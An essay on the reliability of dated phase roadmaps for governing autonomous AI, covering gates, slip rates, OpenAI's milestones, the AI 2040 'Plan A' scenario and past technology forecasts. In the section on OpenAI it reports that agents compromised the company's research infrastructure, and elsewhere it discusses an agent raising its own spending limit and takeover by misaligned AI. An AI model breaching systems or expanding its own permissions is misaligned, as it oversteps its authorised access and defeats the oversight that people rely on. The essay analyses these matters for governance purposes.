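# How reliable are dated phase roadmaps for governing the arrival of autonomous AI?

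## What is a dated phase roadmap?

A dated phase roadmap is a plan that divides a change into stages and gives each stage a calendar date and, usually, a milestone, which is a named result due by that date. Engineers have drawn up such plans for spacecraft and computer chips, and diplomats once drew one up for a peace settlement. AI companies now publish them too. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced two dated stages for its own work: an AI system able to serve as a research intern by September 2026, and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

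Dated phase roadmaps matter most for autonomous technology. Autonomy is the degree to which an AI system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, so planners can divide it into stages. A regulator may use the dates to decide when its rules must be ready, and a company may use them to decide when its staff can stop checking a machine's work.

### Four kinds of date

A date on a chart can mean four different things. Two of these are a forecast, which states what its author expects to happen, and a target, which states what someone intends. According to OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online textbook, businesses often confuse the two, and too often set goals without a plan for reaching them or a forecast of whether they are realistic.

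A forecast is wrong if the event comes earlier or later than predicted, and two years early is as bad a miss as two years late. If the forecast gave a probability, a single event cannot show whether it was accurate. One has to collect many forecasts made at, say, 70% and check whether about seven in ten came true. A target, by contrast, is missed only if its owner has not reached it by the date, so early arrival counts as success. This difference matters a good deal for AI because people are least ready for early arrival.

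A backcast is a plan that starts from a desired future and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts studies of the future by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to achieve a target chosen in advance. Backcasting addresses the third question, so a backcast can be sound even if nobody expects its end state to come about. It fails when its steps do not connect the present to that end state. *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) works back from a Danish region that supplies all its own energy from renewable sources in 2050. It puts the region's available renewable resources at 129 petajoules and its demand without savings and efficiency measures at 187, so the region could not meet the target at that level of demand. Those measures could cut demand to 75 petajoules,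 which may make the target achievable, though energy conversion losses reduce the margin.

A legal deadline is a date by which the law requires someone to act. Anyone who misses it has broken the law, whatever they expected or intended. The US Environmental Protection Agency missed a February 1991 deadline for guidelines on toxic industrial discharges, then argued in federal court that the date was only a target. The court rejected the argument and found the agency in violation of the statute, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Reilly* (1992).

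Finding a breach does not produce the missing rules, though. In *State of Ill. v. Gorsuch* (1981), the federal district court in Washington, D.C. described three years of efforts to get hazardous-waste regulations from the same agency. The statute required them by April 1978. In January 1979 the court ordered the agency to issue them by December 1979. That month it set a new deadline of fall 1980, and in April 1981 it was still issuing directions.

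That history illustrates slip rate, which is how far a milestone's expected date moves divided by the time that passes while it moves. In the eleven months from January to December 1979, the date slipped by roughly ten months, a slip rate of about 0.9. A rate of zero means the plan is holding, while at a rate of one the date moves back a month every month and the milestone never gets nearer. If the rate *s* stays constant and below one, a milestone first expected in *T* months arrives after *T*/(1 − *s*) months, so a two-year wait becomes four years at a slip rate of 0.5. A negative rate means the date is moving earlier, and at −0.5 the same two-year wait shrinks to sixteen months.

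The same date can be a target in one statement and a forecast in another. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target: "Our goal is by March 2028 to have a true automated AI researcher" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). Elsewhere, OpenAI lists building such a researcher among its three main goals, but attaches the date to a tentative forecast, an "internal belief" that by then AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of its research alongside its own people. If AI does a third of the company's research in March 2028, the forecast will have come true, but the target will arguably have been missed. Anyone scoring the plan therefore has to decide beforehand which statement to use.

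### Layers, links and a chart from 1963

People use the word "roadmap" for many kinds of documents. *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), a guide from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes the standard kind. Planners start from a need, then set out the system requirements, the performance targets, the alternative technologies that might meet those targets, and the milestones.

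The chart normally stacks this material in layers, with time running from left to right. *Roadmapping Field Study Update 2023* (Schimpf, Phaal and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual layers as markets, products and technologies, and reduces the content of any roadmap to six questions: why act, what to do, how, who, where and when. Links between the layers show dependencies, such as a product that cannot ship until a certain component works. A reader who learns that the component is a year late can use these links to trace what else will be late. A 2015 survey in the same series found that organisations mainly used roadmaps to look up to five years ahead, and rarely further.

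Kerr and Phaal, in *Technology roadmapping*, trace the practice to American aerospace in the early 1960s. Their earliest example from NASA is a 1963 chart from a lecture on nuclear rockets, which the lecturers described as "a coarse roadmap of space missions". It is a three-by-three grid, with columns running from Earth orbit to the Moon to the planets and rows from unmanned missions through early crewed flights to operational ones. The chart had phases and dependencies, since long stays on the Moon would depend on experience in Earth orbit, but it had no dates. The lecturers gave those in words, predicting a lunar base probably in the later 1970s and crewed flights to Mars or Venus probably after 1980. No lunar base has been built, and the Mars prediction cannot yet be wrong because it gave no latest date.

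Boeing drew an "evolution chart" for Mars instruments in 1967, and the US Air Force had a roadmap for digital flight control by 1973. The most modern-looking of these early charts comes from a 1976 study Lockheed did for NASA on civil uses for remotely piloted aircraft (drones). It shows three classes of customer, the aircraft for each, and the research underneath. The same chart also includes certification, regulation and insurance.

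Motorola, the electronics company, made the method famous. Its managers worked on roadmaps from the mid-1970s to match expensive investments in fast-changing technologies to the products they hoped to sell. In 1987, Willyard and McClees described the process in the first journal article on it. The central chart put the product plan and the technology forecast on one timeline, so roadmaps combined targets with forecasts from early on. A "minority report" accompanied the chart so that ideas without a persuasive backer could still reach senior management.

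Motorola's people defended roadmaps on grounds other than the accuracy of their dates. Bob Galvin, its former chief executive, wrote that roadmaps "communicate visions, attract resources from business and government, stimulate investigations, and monitor progress". Willyard and McClees thought the greatest value lay in the discipline of the process more than in the finished document. In 1997 a working group of EIRMA, a European association of industrial research managers, took a similar view. It held that time is the prime parameter of a roadmap, but also that a roadmap is a "living document" that constantly evolves as circumstances change. These two ideas are in tension, because it is very hard to show that a constantly revised plan was wrong unless somebody keeps the old editions.

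The 2003 "Roadmap for Peace" between Israelis and Palestinians put the word "roadmap" into newspapers. It had three phases, with target dates and benchmarks. Its sponsors called it "performance-based", meaning that the pace would depend on whether the parties met their obligations, so the benchmarks were to take priority where they conflicted with the dates. Anyone who writes a plan with both has to decide which takes priority.

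### Gates

A gate is a decision point at which a plan may move to its next stage, stay where it is, or go back. For example, a company might hand its supplier invoices to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions in software. At first, a person approves every payment. Later, the agent pays on its own and a person spot-checks one payment in twenty. Finally, the agent works unsupervised.

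A date gate gives the agent more freedom on a set day. If spot checks begin on 1 July 2027, for example, the company can plan its staffing around that date, but the agent gets its new freedom even if it tried to pay a fraudster on 30 June. An evidence gate gives the agent more freedom once it passes a stated test, whatever the date. Spot checks might begin once reviewers have gone through 2,000 payments in a row and corrected no more than two. This takes the agent's record into account, but the company no longer knows when its reviewers will be free for other work. An agent that passes the test in a quiet fortnight may also never have handled the year-end rush.

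An earliest date is a date before which a stage may not begin, even if the agent has passed every test, so a quiet fortnight is not enough to move it forward. A backstop date is a date on which a rule takes effect even if the evidence in question has not arrived. The choice of rule determines who benefits from delay. If the rule is that spot checks begin on 31 December even without a verdict from the reviewers, people who want more autonomy for the agent benefit from a late verdict. Delay works against them if the rule is instead that the agent loses access to the bank account on that date.

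The US Congress chose a restrictive default for hazardous waste. Frustrated with the pace of the Environmental Protection Agency, it wrote much of the regulatory detail itself when it amended the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), according to *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*. The new law banned land disposal of particular wastes from specified dates unless the disposal complied with the agency's rules. Earlier delays had left disposal without a rule, but now disposal would have to stop if the agency was late. The law shows that the default matters as much as the date.

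AI developers use their own terms for evidence gates. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. A model that crosses one faces more restrictions, unlike the invoice agent, which gets more freedom for a good score. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking such thresholds to safeguards. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the invoice agent, the 2,000 payments would be one part of a safety case, and the company would presumably also want evidence that the agent cannot raise its own spending limit.

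### Two predictions in one plan

A plan for autonomous AI contains two predictions, though either may be unstated. The first is capability arrival, when a system will be able to do the work. The second is safeguard readiness, when the monitoring, security, rules and trained people will be in place. The two depend on different work by different people, so one can happen early and the other late.

Suppose planners expect the safeguards in January 2028 and the capability in July, a margin of six months. The capability then comes four months early, in March, and the safeguards come five months late, in June. Neither error is large, but together they leave the system without safeguards for three months. Averaging the errors would hide the problem, because one is early and the other late, so their mean is only half a month. The opposite errors, early safeguards and a late capability, would waste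 some money but not create this danger.

OpenAI's plan set a date for a capability milestone but no matching date for safeguards. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its research-intern milestone on time. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company was judging this by its own metrics. The milestone was also fairly forgiving, since it called for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also wrote that it "cannot assume" that progress in safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) will keep pace with capabilities.

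The company had recent grounds for saying so. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August it added further restrictions after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, as defined in its frontier safety framework. A capability threshold prompted these further restrictions, and the roadmap's dates played no part. The restrictions were narrow, however, because although the computing power going to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2% in the following week, increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop.

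OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), on the day the company announced its milestone. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) quotes him on what would follow if machines kept getting smarter this fast: "I am concerned no one is prepared." He thought AI labs might need to slow down when they could no longer show with confidence that their systems were safe. A company can therefore meet its dates while its chief scientist doubts that anyone is ready for what comes next.

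### What "reliable" can mean

Someone who calls a roadmap reliable may mean that its dates are accurate, so that milestones arrive on or near schedule and slip rates stay near zero. This is the easiest sense to check, provided the roadmap defines its milestones clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether they happened.

Or the person may mean that the roadmap helped suppliers, researchers and regulators prepare for the same thing at about the same time. Nearly all of Galvin's claims for roadmaps are about this kind of coordination, and Garcia and Bray list consensus and coordination alongside forecasting as the main uses. A roadmap can coordinate people well even when its dates are wrong, if everyone uses the same dates and revises them together, but even accurate dates won't help if nobody acts on them.

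The remaining sense of reliability is safety when the dates are wrong, such as when a capability arrives a year early or the safeguards are unfinished on the day a gate should open. The invoice company's plan would be accurate and convenient but unsafe if the company moved to spot checks on 1 July 2027 as promised, with its staff redeployed, but with an agent that should never have left the approval stage. A rival that waited for the evidence might run two years behind its own schedule and lose only time and money. For unsupervised work by very capable AI, safety under wrong dates should matter most, because a company can reschedule a late milestone but cannot always undo the damage from an early one.

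## What does working backwards from a desired future add?

Backcasting grew out of energy studies after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Forecasters at the time extended the growth in energy demand by some decades and worked out how many power stations their country would need. Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, asked instead what a country that ran on efficiency and renewable sources would look like, and how it could get there. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy, in *Integrated Backcasting*, trace the name to John Robinson, who introduced it in 1982.

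The case for working backwards, or backcasting, is that forecasts extend present trends, which is little help when those trends are the problem. A forecast of rising electricity demand may help make itself true, because a country that builds power stations to meet it will want to sell the electricity. Karl Dreborg set out the reasoning in *Essence of Backcasting* (1996), which The Cynefin Co counts among the defining articles on the method. He thought backcasting most useful when a problem is complex, small adjustments will not solve it, dominant trends are part of it, markets do not account for much of the harm, and there is enough time for deliberate choice. The race to build more capable AI arguably meets the first four conditions, but it is much less certain that there is enough time.

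*Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed working backwards from a desired future for changes over 20 to 100 years. The analyst first decides what the study is for and turns the desired future into specific goals and constraints, such as a limit on emissions in the final year. The analyst then describes the present system and lists things the plan cannot control, such as population growth. The next step is to build a scenario that connects the present to the end point and examine its social, economic and environmental effects. If the scenario misses a goal or breaks a constraint, the analyst revises the scenario and examines it again.

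Later versions of the method are often workshops. In a guide from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), participants start from a future they have already described, list the changes it would require, test and refine the list, and choose a pathway. They then draw up an action plan that puts the key steps, events and decisions on a timeline. So a backcast can end up as a dated phase roadmap, but its dates are set by counting back from the goal. If a city wants a metro line running by 2040 and construction takes eight years, work has to start by 2032.

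### What came of the Dutch exercises

The Netherlands has often used backcasting. Its Novel Protein Foods project, which TU Delft (2007) uses as a teaching example, started from a vision of 2040 in which new protein foods replace 40% of meat. Participants then considered what changes this would require and who would have to make them. Thirty researchers and nine institutes took part, with government and company funding.

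Jaco Quist, a researcher at Delft, revisited several backcasting exercises seven to ten years after they had ended. His *Backcasting for a sustainable future* was the first book to investigate systematically what such exercises had led to. Quist, Thissen and Vergragt (2011) concluded in *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* that an exercise can produce substantial follow-up but does not do so automatically. The follow-up that did appear was limited to niches, or small clusters of research and business activity, and the wider system changed little.

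This evidence is modest, because case studies cannot show what the same companies would have done without the exercise, and a cluster of research projects does not put a country on course to replace 40% of its meat. Still, the niches suggest that a shared picture of the future can get people working on the same thing, which is the kind of reliability Galvin claimed for Motorola's roadmaps.

### Two workshops on AI

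In June 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, and the Long Run Institute held a workshop in Washington, D.C. that applied backcasting to AI. It came out of a two-year collaboration between them, according to SIERC's *New Report* (2025). The proceedings, *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (RAND, 2025), describe a novel combination of backcasting and history, and compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and electricity. The combination makes sense because anyone backcasting needs to know how long each step will take, and past technologies are one of the few sources of evidence. It is too early to know whether the workshop changed anything, since a follow-up at the same interval as Quist's would fall between 2031 and 2034.

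Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) describes a more recent exercise that started from two futures instead of one. On 29 and 30 July 2026, 46 leaders from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations worked backwards from two very different AI scenarios to find actions worth taking in 2026 whichever came about. The participants disagreed sharply about how likely each scenario was, but support was clearer for some measures, including using taxation and public procurement to share the wealth from AI. An action that helps in both futures does not depend on getting the forecast right, though it may also be too mild for the worse of the two.

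### Plan A, from 2027 to 2040

Probably the most detailed plan of this kind for AI is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a US research non-profit, published on 9 July 2026. The group had previously written *AI 2027*, a forecast. In its announcement, it calls the new scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". *AI 2040* describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, from 2030 to 2040. The story runs forwards, year by year, but like backcasting it addresses how to reach a chosen end.

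*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a story written partly as a test. It argues that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible scenario in which they succeed, and it calls this test "scenario scrutiny".

| Year in the scenario | What changes | What triggers the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | AI agents become a second workforce, Congress passes a weak transparency law, and AI dominates the presidential election | No gate, though the election has a fixed date |
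| 2029 | The US and China declare their AI chips and pause the training of new models | A political decision, with no stated test |
| 2030 | Training restarts under shared rules | An agreement, backed by evidence that neither side is hiding many chips |
| 2030–35 | Both countries raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate | Evidence of safety: they slow down whenever confidence falls short |
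| 2035 | The increase in capability pauses | A capability level: AI matches top human experts in every field |
| 2040 | Governments hand some final decisions to AI systems | Evidence of safety: near-certainty that the systems are aligned |
| After the handover | Development of superintelligence resumes | Stricter evidence of safety |

The timing of this plan depends mainly on conditions rather than dates. The pause in 2035 would come in 2033 if AI reached expert level then. The handover has no fixed date either. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the plan's conditions allow the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The 2040 date is the authors' guess at when the evidence would be good enough for a handover, not an earliest date or a deadline.

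The tests are less definite than they look in the table. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes the minimum capability for handing work over to AI as the ability to automate both AI research and ongoing technical safety work. That level depends on how good AI systems turn out to be at safety work compared with everything else. If they are worse at safety work, they might need to be extraordinarily good at AI research before they qualify, which would make the waiting period more dangerous.

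The missing test in 2029 is more serious, because every later stage depends on that first decision. As a remedy, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested that people who disagree about how fast AI will progress could agree in advance on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occurred within a given period. Both sides could accept this, since sceptics expect the triggers never to occur and worriers expect that they will. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, liked the idea in theory but asked who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, since people have rushed past many earlier red lines "almost without a second thought". His worry is fair, and it applies to any evidence gate that nobody has the power to enforce.

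### Why not wait for certainty?

If evidence matters more than dates, a planner might prefer to stop AI development and wait for as long as it takes. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) sets out the scenario authors' three reasons against this. Alexander wrote parts of the scenario but is not listed as an author.

The first reason to limit the delay is that treaties collapse. The START agreements on nuclear arms lasted a few decades and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years, so the two governments should get what they want from a deal within a decade or two. The second is cheating. Alexander estimates that a government could hide about 1.5% of chips, and the authors calculate that a secret project of that size would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The third is that chips and algorithms keep improving, until a university laboratory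 might be able to train a dangerous system in a project too small for inspectors to find. That could take a few decades. Alexander adds that a long delay leaves the world exposed to other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, that AI might help to prevent.

Plan A's rule for the handover is to wait for the evidence, but its reasons for going ahead at all are about time running out. A government in 2045 with a weakening treaty and no solution to alignment would have to choose between waiting and going ahead.

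The scenario also sketches a Plan S, which would halt frontier AI for at least several years. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prefers this plan. He expects people who use AI systems to help with alignment work to converge on wrong answers, and thinks the best thing Plan A could do is produce evidence frightening enough to make leaders switch to Plan S. The authors are sympathetic, and in passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040* they write that Plan S is preferable if the deal is stable and if building more capable systems early does little for safety. But they doubt the deal would be stable, because they think even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so.

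*A Narrow Path* (2024), a three-phase plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is closer to Plan S. Its first phase aims for 20 years without superintelligence. Counted from publication, that ends in 2044, only four years after the handover in Plan A. The bigger difference is that the 20 years are a minimum, which sets an earliest date, whereas Plan A would move as fast as the evidence allowed. A minimum reduces the risk of moving ahead because a test was passed too soon, but it doesn't prevent a treaty from failing before the 20 years are over.

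### What happens if the deal breaks

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson raises what is probably the most important technical objection. Plan A holds back algorithmic progress but lets countries keep building data centres, on the grounds that larger models with readable reasoning are safer than smaller, cleverer ones. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by the start of 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster.

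Each tenfold increase makes the explosion five times faster, so two make it 25 times faster and four make it 625 times faster. If it would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A longer deal therefore leaves less time to react when it ends.

"Mutually assured compute destruction" is meant to deal with this problem. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each side could destroy or disable the other's if the deal broke down. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival country to keep running.

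Davidson doubts that a government would go through with the destruction. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages a country from attacking first. Here it would discourage China from destroying American data centres after an American breach, because China would lose its own. The factories that make chips and robots would also have to be destroyed, or the cheating country could quickly rebuild, and that would mean destroying most of the physical economy. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, Larsen, the plan's lead author, thinks more data centres are a good idea only if fast growth in computing power brings large benefits and both verification and the destruction mechanism are reliable.

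Davidson would reverse the order by holding hardware roughly constant at first and letting software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could add data centres later, whereas a government that started with data centres would struggle to persuade anyone to demolish them. He leans towards this order but isn't sure of it, and he remains sympathetic to the plan overall. His criticism shows the value of writing plans out in detail, because he could make it only once the plan specified how much computing power there would be in each year.

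### Can the politics work?

Many critics think the deal itself is the implausible part. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that inspections cannot make a deal attractive to a country that dislikes its terms. China's leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under international rules. *AI 2040* replies that China is behind, so it would benefit from an enforced tie. That argument is somewhat persuasive, but it depends on the American lead, and it explains why China would sign better than it explains why the United States would.

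Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, objected to buying time, asking what anyone could have learned about making 2026 systems safe by pausing AI in 2023. Larsen replied that Plan A recommends "scaling quickly" to expert-level AI and pausing only then. Tabarrok was not persuaded, since "Buy Time" is the first of the plan's four principles. Larsen is right about the main pause, which comes when there are expert-level systems to study and use for alignment work. But he did not address the 2029 halt to new training runs. Tabarrok's question does apply to that halt, which is mostly meant to let inspectors count chips.

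Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, advised the authors to remove all the dates. He thought readers would fixate on 2040 and miss the details, which he considered the valuable part. He also found it hard to tell which events the authors were recommending and which they had included for realism. Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates the two. Zvi defended the dates, arguing that a story has to pick one possible future and that critics would have mocked a plan without dates. Ngo and Zvi are both partly right. Davidson could not have done his calculations without dates, but readers who take 2040 as a forecast have misunderstood the plan.

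### What the dates are worth

The authors do not expect Plan A to happen, though low odds do not make a backcast unsound. Hamamoto reports that five of them put its chances at between 3% and 15%, and those of Plan D, an unrestrained race, at 25% to 50%. Eli Lifland, another author, estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if governments attempt Plan A from early 2029, and 25% under Plan D, though he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures. Multiplying the five authors' estimates for Plan A by Lifland's 72% gives a chance of roughly 2% to 11% that the world both follows the plan and avoids such a takeover. The chance that it does so on the scenario's timetable must be lower.

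A backcast still relies on forecasts. Plan A assumes that without a deal, AI would fully automate AI research in 2030, and the whole sequence depends on that year. If superintelligence were many decades away, governments would be accepting intrusive controls on computing for little benefit, and *A short summary of AI 2040* expresses regret that so little was written about slower progress. Faster progress would be worse. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded less than three weeks after the plan came out, the group's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a median estimate of the end of 2028 for full automation. The president in the scenario proposes the deal in 2029. Kokotajlo's estimate therefore implies about an even chance that the intelligence explosion begins before the negotiations meant to prevent it. This is also why Dreborg's fifth condition is so doubtful for AI. Plan A is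 largely an attempt to create the time for deliberate choice that backcasting normally assumes.

The order of the steps is also open to revision. In the same interview, Kokotajlo thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, instead of waiting for an international deal. The authors have kept a public changelog, with entries as late as 23 September 2026, so readers can at least see some of the changes.

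Lead times are more reliable. Alexander estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. For inspectors to use it at the start of 2029, engineers have to begin between the start of 2027 and the start of 2028. This calculation does not depend on whether a president will propose the deal or whether China will accept it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the initial hardware would cost only single-digit billions of dollars. If governments wait until a deal looks likely before they pay for the equipment, they may have nothing to verify it with.

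## How did technology roadmaps compare with what happened?

Like Plan A, most dated roadmaps depend on forecasts. Several researchers have scored old collections of technology predictions. The predictions' success rates range from 14% to 76%, and a good part of that gap comes from differences in the scoring rules.

### Scores from 14% to 76%

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each prediction on a five-point scale that ran from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What?". Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. About 45% met that standard, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The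 Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

The success rate was about 80% for computers and communications and below about 50% in other fields. The judges gave high marks to the predictions of cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, and the lowest marks to those of human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives. Albright attributes the success in computing to long trends of rising capability and falling cost, already under way in 1967, which a forecaster could extend. All hundred predictions had the same 33-year horizon, so they cannot show whether longer forecasts are less accurate.

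Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than this record warranted. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, and Muehlhauser reasonably takes this as roughly their confidence in those estimates. He points out that the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener treated as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning chances between about 17% and 83%. They must therefore have given the hundred innovations on the main list chances above 83%.

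Albright's panel judged whether things had happened by 2000, while *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether 300 technology forecasts came true at about the right time. A forecast succeeded if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. By this rule, Altman's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, set in October 2025, would count as a success if the researcher arrived between about mid-2027 and the end of 2028.

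*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38–39% of the forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with only 14% of the longer ones. Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes, of which only the horizon and the forecasting method had a significant effect. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies did better than the rest, though the data did not show why.

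A follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), looked only at forecasts of ten years or more. They came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and covered economics, population and energy as well as technology. Mullins's team could verify 435 of the forecasts, and 152 of those (35%) succeeded under the same 30% rule. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years and 36% beyond that, so longer forecasts succeeded about as often as ten-year ones.

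This result is hard to reconcile with the 14% in the earlier study. The wider range of subjects does not explain the difference, since technology forecasts alone scored 37%. The choice of documents probably matters more. Two NASA studies that extended existing trends got 34 of 65 forecasts right, while a 1964 RAND study based mostly on expert opinion got 11 of 61.

Mullins concludes that every forecasting method beats an uninformed guess, which she estimates would succeed 21% of the time. Her figures do not support this for expert opinion, which succeeded less often than the guess, and the statistical test showed only that the shortfall might be due to chance. Quantitative trend analysis succeeded almost half the time.

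Both studies also found that forecast events happened early about as often as they happened late. But Mullins could measure timing errors only when the event had happened, which was true of 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis. The comparison leaves out events that still haven't happened decades after their forecast date, so the finding understates how often events happen later than forecast.

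Kott and Perconti's own result is much more favorable. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each statement from 0 to 1, giving a 1 if anyone in the world had a fully tested system, offered one for sale or used one, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Information technologies such as sensors and command systems averaged 0.87, while physical technologies such as guns and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright found a similar split. All the forecasts were made 20 to 30 years ahead, so this study cannot show how the forecast horizon affects accuracy either.

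The scoring was fairly generous. The list includes one source's forecast of an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another's forecast of no such guns on aircraft or land vehicles, so one of the two was likely to score well whatever happened. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the statements pointed to lines of research that were still active and promising, which is a much easier test to pass.

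The bigger difference from Fye and colleagues is how Kott and Perconti treat early arrival. They would count a 1996 forecast of a weapon in 2020 as right if the weapon appeared in 2005. The forecast would be wrong under the 30% rule, which accepts only arrivals from late 2012 to early 2027. People who write safety rules need the stricter test, because early arrival is their main worry.

None of these studies counts technologies that arrived without being forecast. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most profound limitation of their work, because a country can suffer as badly from an unexpected weapon as from the failure of an expected one to arrive.

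### Vague wording and missing records

Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed these and similar studies for a grant-making foundation in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, and commissioned the one by Mullins. He gives no success rate of his own, and mainly concludes that we can learn little of value from past forecasting exercises about how accurate long-range forecasts are.

One reason is vague wording. In 1964 forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled this forecast in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. "Automated AI researcher" is similarly vague. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to check, because it can be compared with the measured figure of about 370.

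Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at 232 million. Mullins's team found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted people from the age of 15. Other forecasts were about Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer existed by the forecast dates. Of the 761 forecasts that were otherwise fit to assess, more than 300 could not be verified. Her 35% figure is too high if obscure subjects were also harder to predict, but there is no way to know whether they were.

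Even an unambiguous success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. A forecaster can get a high success rate by predicting near-certainties, such as the world's population staying above five billion. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and researchers rarely had a simple baseline, such as extrapolating the trend, to compare the forecasts with. Muehlhauser also found that even the best-known exercises apparently had no plan to check their forecasts later, which would have given participants little incentive to be accurate.

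Roadmaps avoid some of these problems. Many attach a number to a year, and some appear in regular editions that anyone can compare.

### Four roadmaps and their dates

Chipmakers probably kept the most thorough roadmap of any industry. It began as an American plan in the 1990s and later became international, with tables of technical targets reaching about fifteen years ahead. According to *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), it gave rival manufacturers, their suppliers and university researchers a forum to agree on what the industry needed, in the hope that they would share the cost of research more evenly. The tables marked unsolved problems in red. Design & Reuse, a trade publication, reported that the industry had solved only a few of the red items from 1999 by the 2001 edition, which moved some others back by a year or more.

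This seems to have worked well for coordination. A company that made lenses could see in which year its customers would need a sharper one. If anything, the dates for shrinking chip features were too late, since by 1999 the industry was at least a year ahead of the 1997 edition.

The dates for particular technologies were much less accurate. Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths draw finer lines. In the late 1990s the industry expected extreme ultraviolet light, which has a very short wavelength, to enter production in about 2005 or 2006 (Nanowerk, 2014). The technology was on industry roadmaps from 2001, according to the chip roadmap's successor (IRDS, 2020). In 2012 the European head of the chipmaker TSMC expected to have fixed the remaining problems within two years (New Electronics). Volume production began in 2019 (Yen, *EUV lithography*), and the first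 commercial electronics made with the technology date from the same year (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*).

The slip rate would have been a useful warning here. Between about 1998 and 2012, the expected date moved from 2005 to 2014, a slip of about 0.64 years per year. At that rate, the two-year wait expected in 2012 becomes five and a half years, which points to late 2017. That is still too early, but much closer to the actual date than 2014.

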